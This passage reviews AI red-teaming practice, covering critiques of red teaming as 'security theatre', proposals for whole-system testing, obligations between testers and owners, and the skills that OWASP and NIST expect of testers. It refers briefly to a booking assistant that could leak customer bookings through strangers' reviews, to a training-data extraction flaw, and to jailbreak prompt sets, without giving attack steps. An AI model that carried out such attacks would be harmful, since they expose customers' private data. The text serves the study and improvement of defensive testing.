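In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, on models from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Anthropic and others, along with 104 research papers. They argue that when companies or governments present AI red teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

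The six exercises had little in common. Some had a specific purpose, such as assessing risks to national security, while others were general searches for "harmful" behaviour. Testers with little time sometimes repeated whatever attack was easiest and left harder risks untested. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and never published the full cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Readers often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed the problems adequately.

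The last criticism seems the most serious. Releasing a model after red teaming is reasonable if the repairs work, but outsiders can't know whether they do without the results of a retest. Feffer and colleagues also note that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers usually lack the power to block it.

They acknowledge that their argument has limits. They studied what companies had made public, and they accept that some companies may do effective work in private. In every case, red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. All six exercises took place before 2024, so they may not reflect current practice.

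The criticism also applies less to a scoped assessment than to a broad claim that a model is safe. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers about the threat model, the testers' access, the measure of success and who will check the fixes. The booking assistant assessment covers most of these, and Microsoft's scheme covers several. But Microsoft decides which of its findings to publish, so outsiders can't judge how well it tested the 100 products.

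Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers, of which 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the team considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. They think the first kind of harm gets too much attention. This criticism applies less to security professionals, since few clients would dispute that sending a customer's booking to a stranger is harmful.

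### Testing whole systems

Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming is too narrow. They object to treating it as a hunt for "gotcha" flags, which fairly describes a CTF exercise. They want teams to test the model and the whole system separately, at every stage from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the product needs AI at all. The travel company could have asked why an assistant that reads strangers' reviews also needs access to customers' bookings.

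Asking this question could prevent more harm than running a long series of prompts, but a tester hired after launch can't redesign the product. The definition is also so broad that red teaming could become another name for risk management. NVIDIA's framework covers a similar range of stages but treats red teaming as a small part of a security programme, which seems a more practical way to divide the work. Majumdar and colleagues warn that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI, and that much of the software their proposal needs doesn't exist yet.

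Sinha and colleagues, who want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, put more emphasis on what testers and system owners owe each other. They say testers should stay within the agreed limits and disclose flaws responsibly, while owners should protect testers legally, let them publish after a grace period and keep them informed about repairs. In one example they give, researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had the same flaw, which better coordination might have prevented.

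This proposal and the "security theatre" paper share three authors, including Feffer and Anusha Sinha, so their agreement that AI red teaming lacks structure isn't independent confirmation. Microsoft's case studies support closer ties with cybersecurity, since an ordinary penetration tester could have found the flaw in the video application. But that tester would have had little preparation to judge how a chatbot should respond to someone who is grieving. Adding AI specialists to a cyber red team would solve this only if the team could also call on people from other fields.

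### What testers are expected to know

OWASP's red-teaming guide lists seven essential competencies:

- the architecture and deployment of generative AI
- adversarial machine learning
- prompt engineering and the behaviour of language models
- security and penetration testing
- social science and ethics
- risk assessment and threat modelling
- technical writing and communication

The list covers the skills of a team, and few individuals would have all seven. It sets no minimum level and requires no particular certificate. The guide's recommendations for continuing education include CTF exercises and interactive tutorials. Commercial courses cover most of the technical subjects but usually little social science. Microsoft's workshop comes closest to covering it, because it includes failures of "Responsible AI".

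OWASP's guide also quotes NIST's guidance on generative AI, which relates the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise. NIST recommends that the team know the field where people will use the system and be aware of its social and cultural setting. For the booking assistant, this might mean including someone who knows how hotels and travel agents exchange customer data.

Other official statements are less specific. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as structured testing, most often by dedicated teams, but the definition included no required skills. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found no clear consensus on the skills and resources that red teaming requires. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly reports that practices vary widely and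 few established standards exist.

Companies that hire testers have to judge their competence themselves. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a firm can test a real system or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* tells buyers to look for realistic threat models and rigorous evaluation. A buyer could also ask for an anonymised report from an earlier client and check whether it gives the number of attempts, the areas left untested and the results of a retest.

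The evidence that trained testers do better assessments is indirect. OWASP quotes NIST's statement about expertise without adding supporting data. Feffer and colleagues found that subject-matter experts explored different risks than crowdworkers did, and in more detail. But the crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months, so the difference may be due to time. The experts also specialized in subjects such as law, healthcare and national security. The comparison suggests that the choice of testers affects what they find, but it doesn't show whether a course in attacking AI systems would make a penetration tester better at assessing them.
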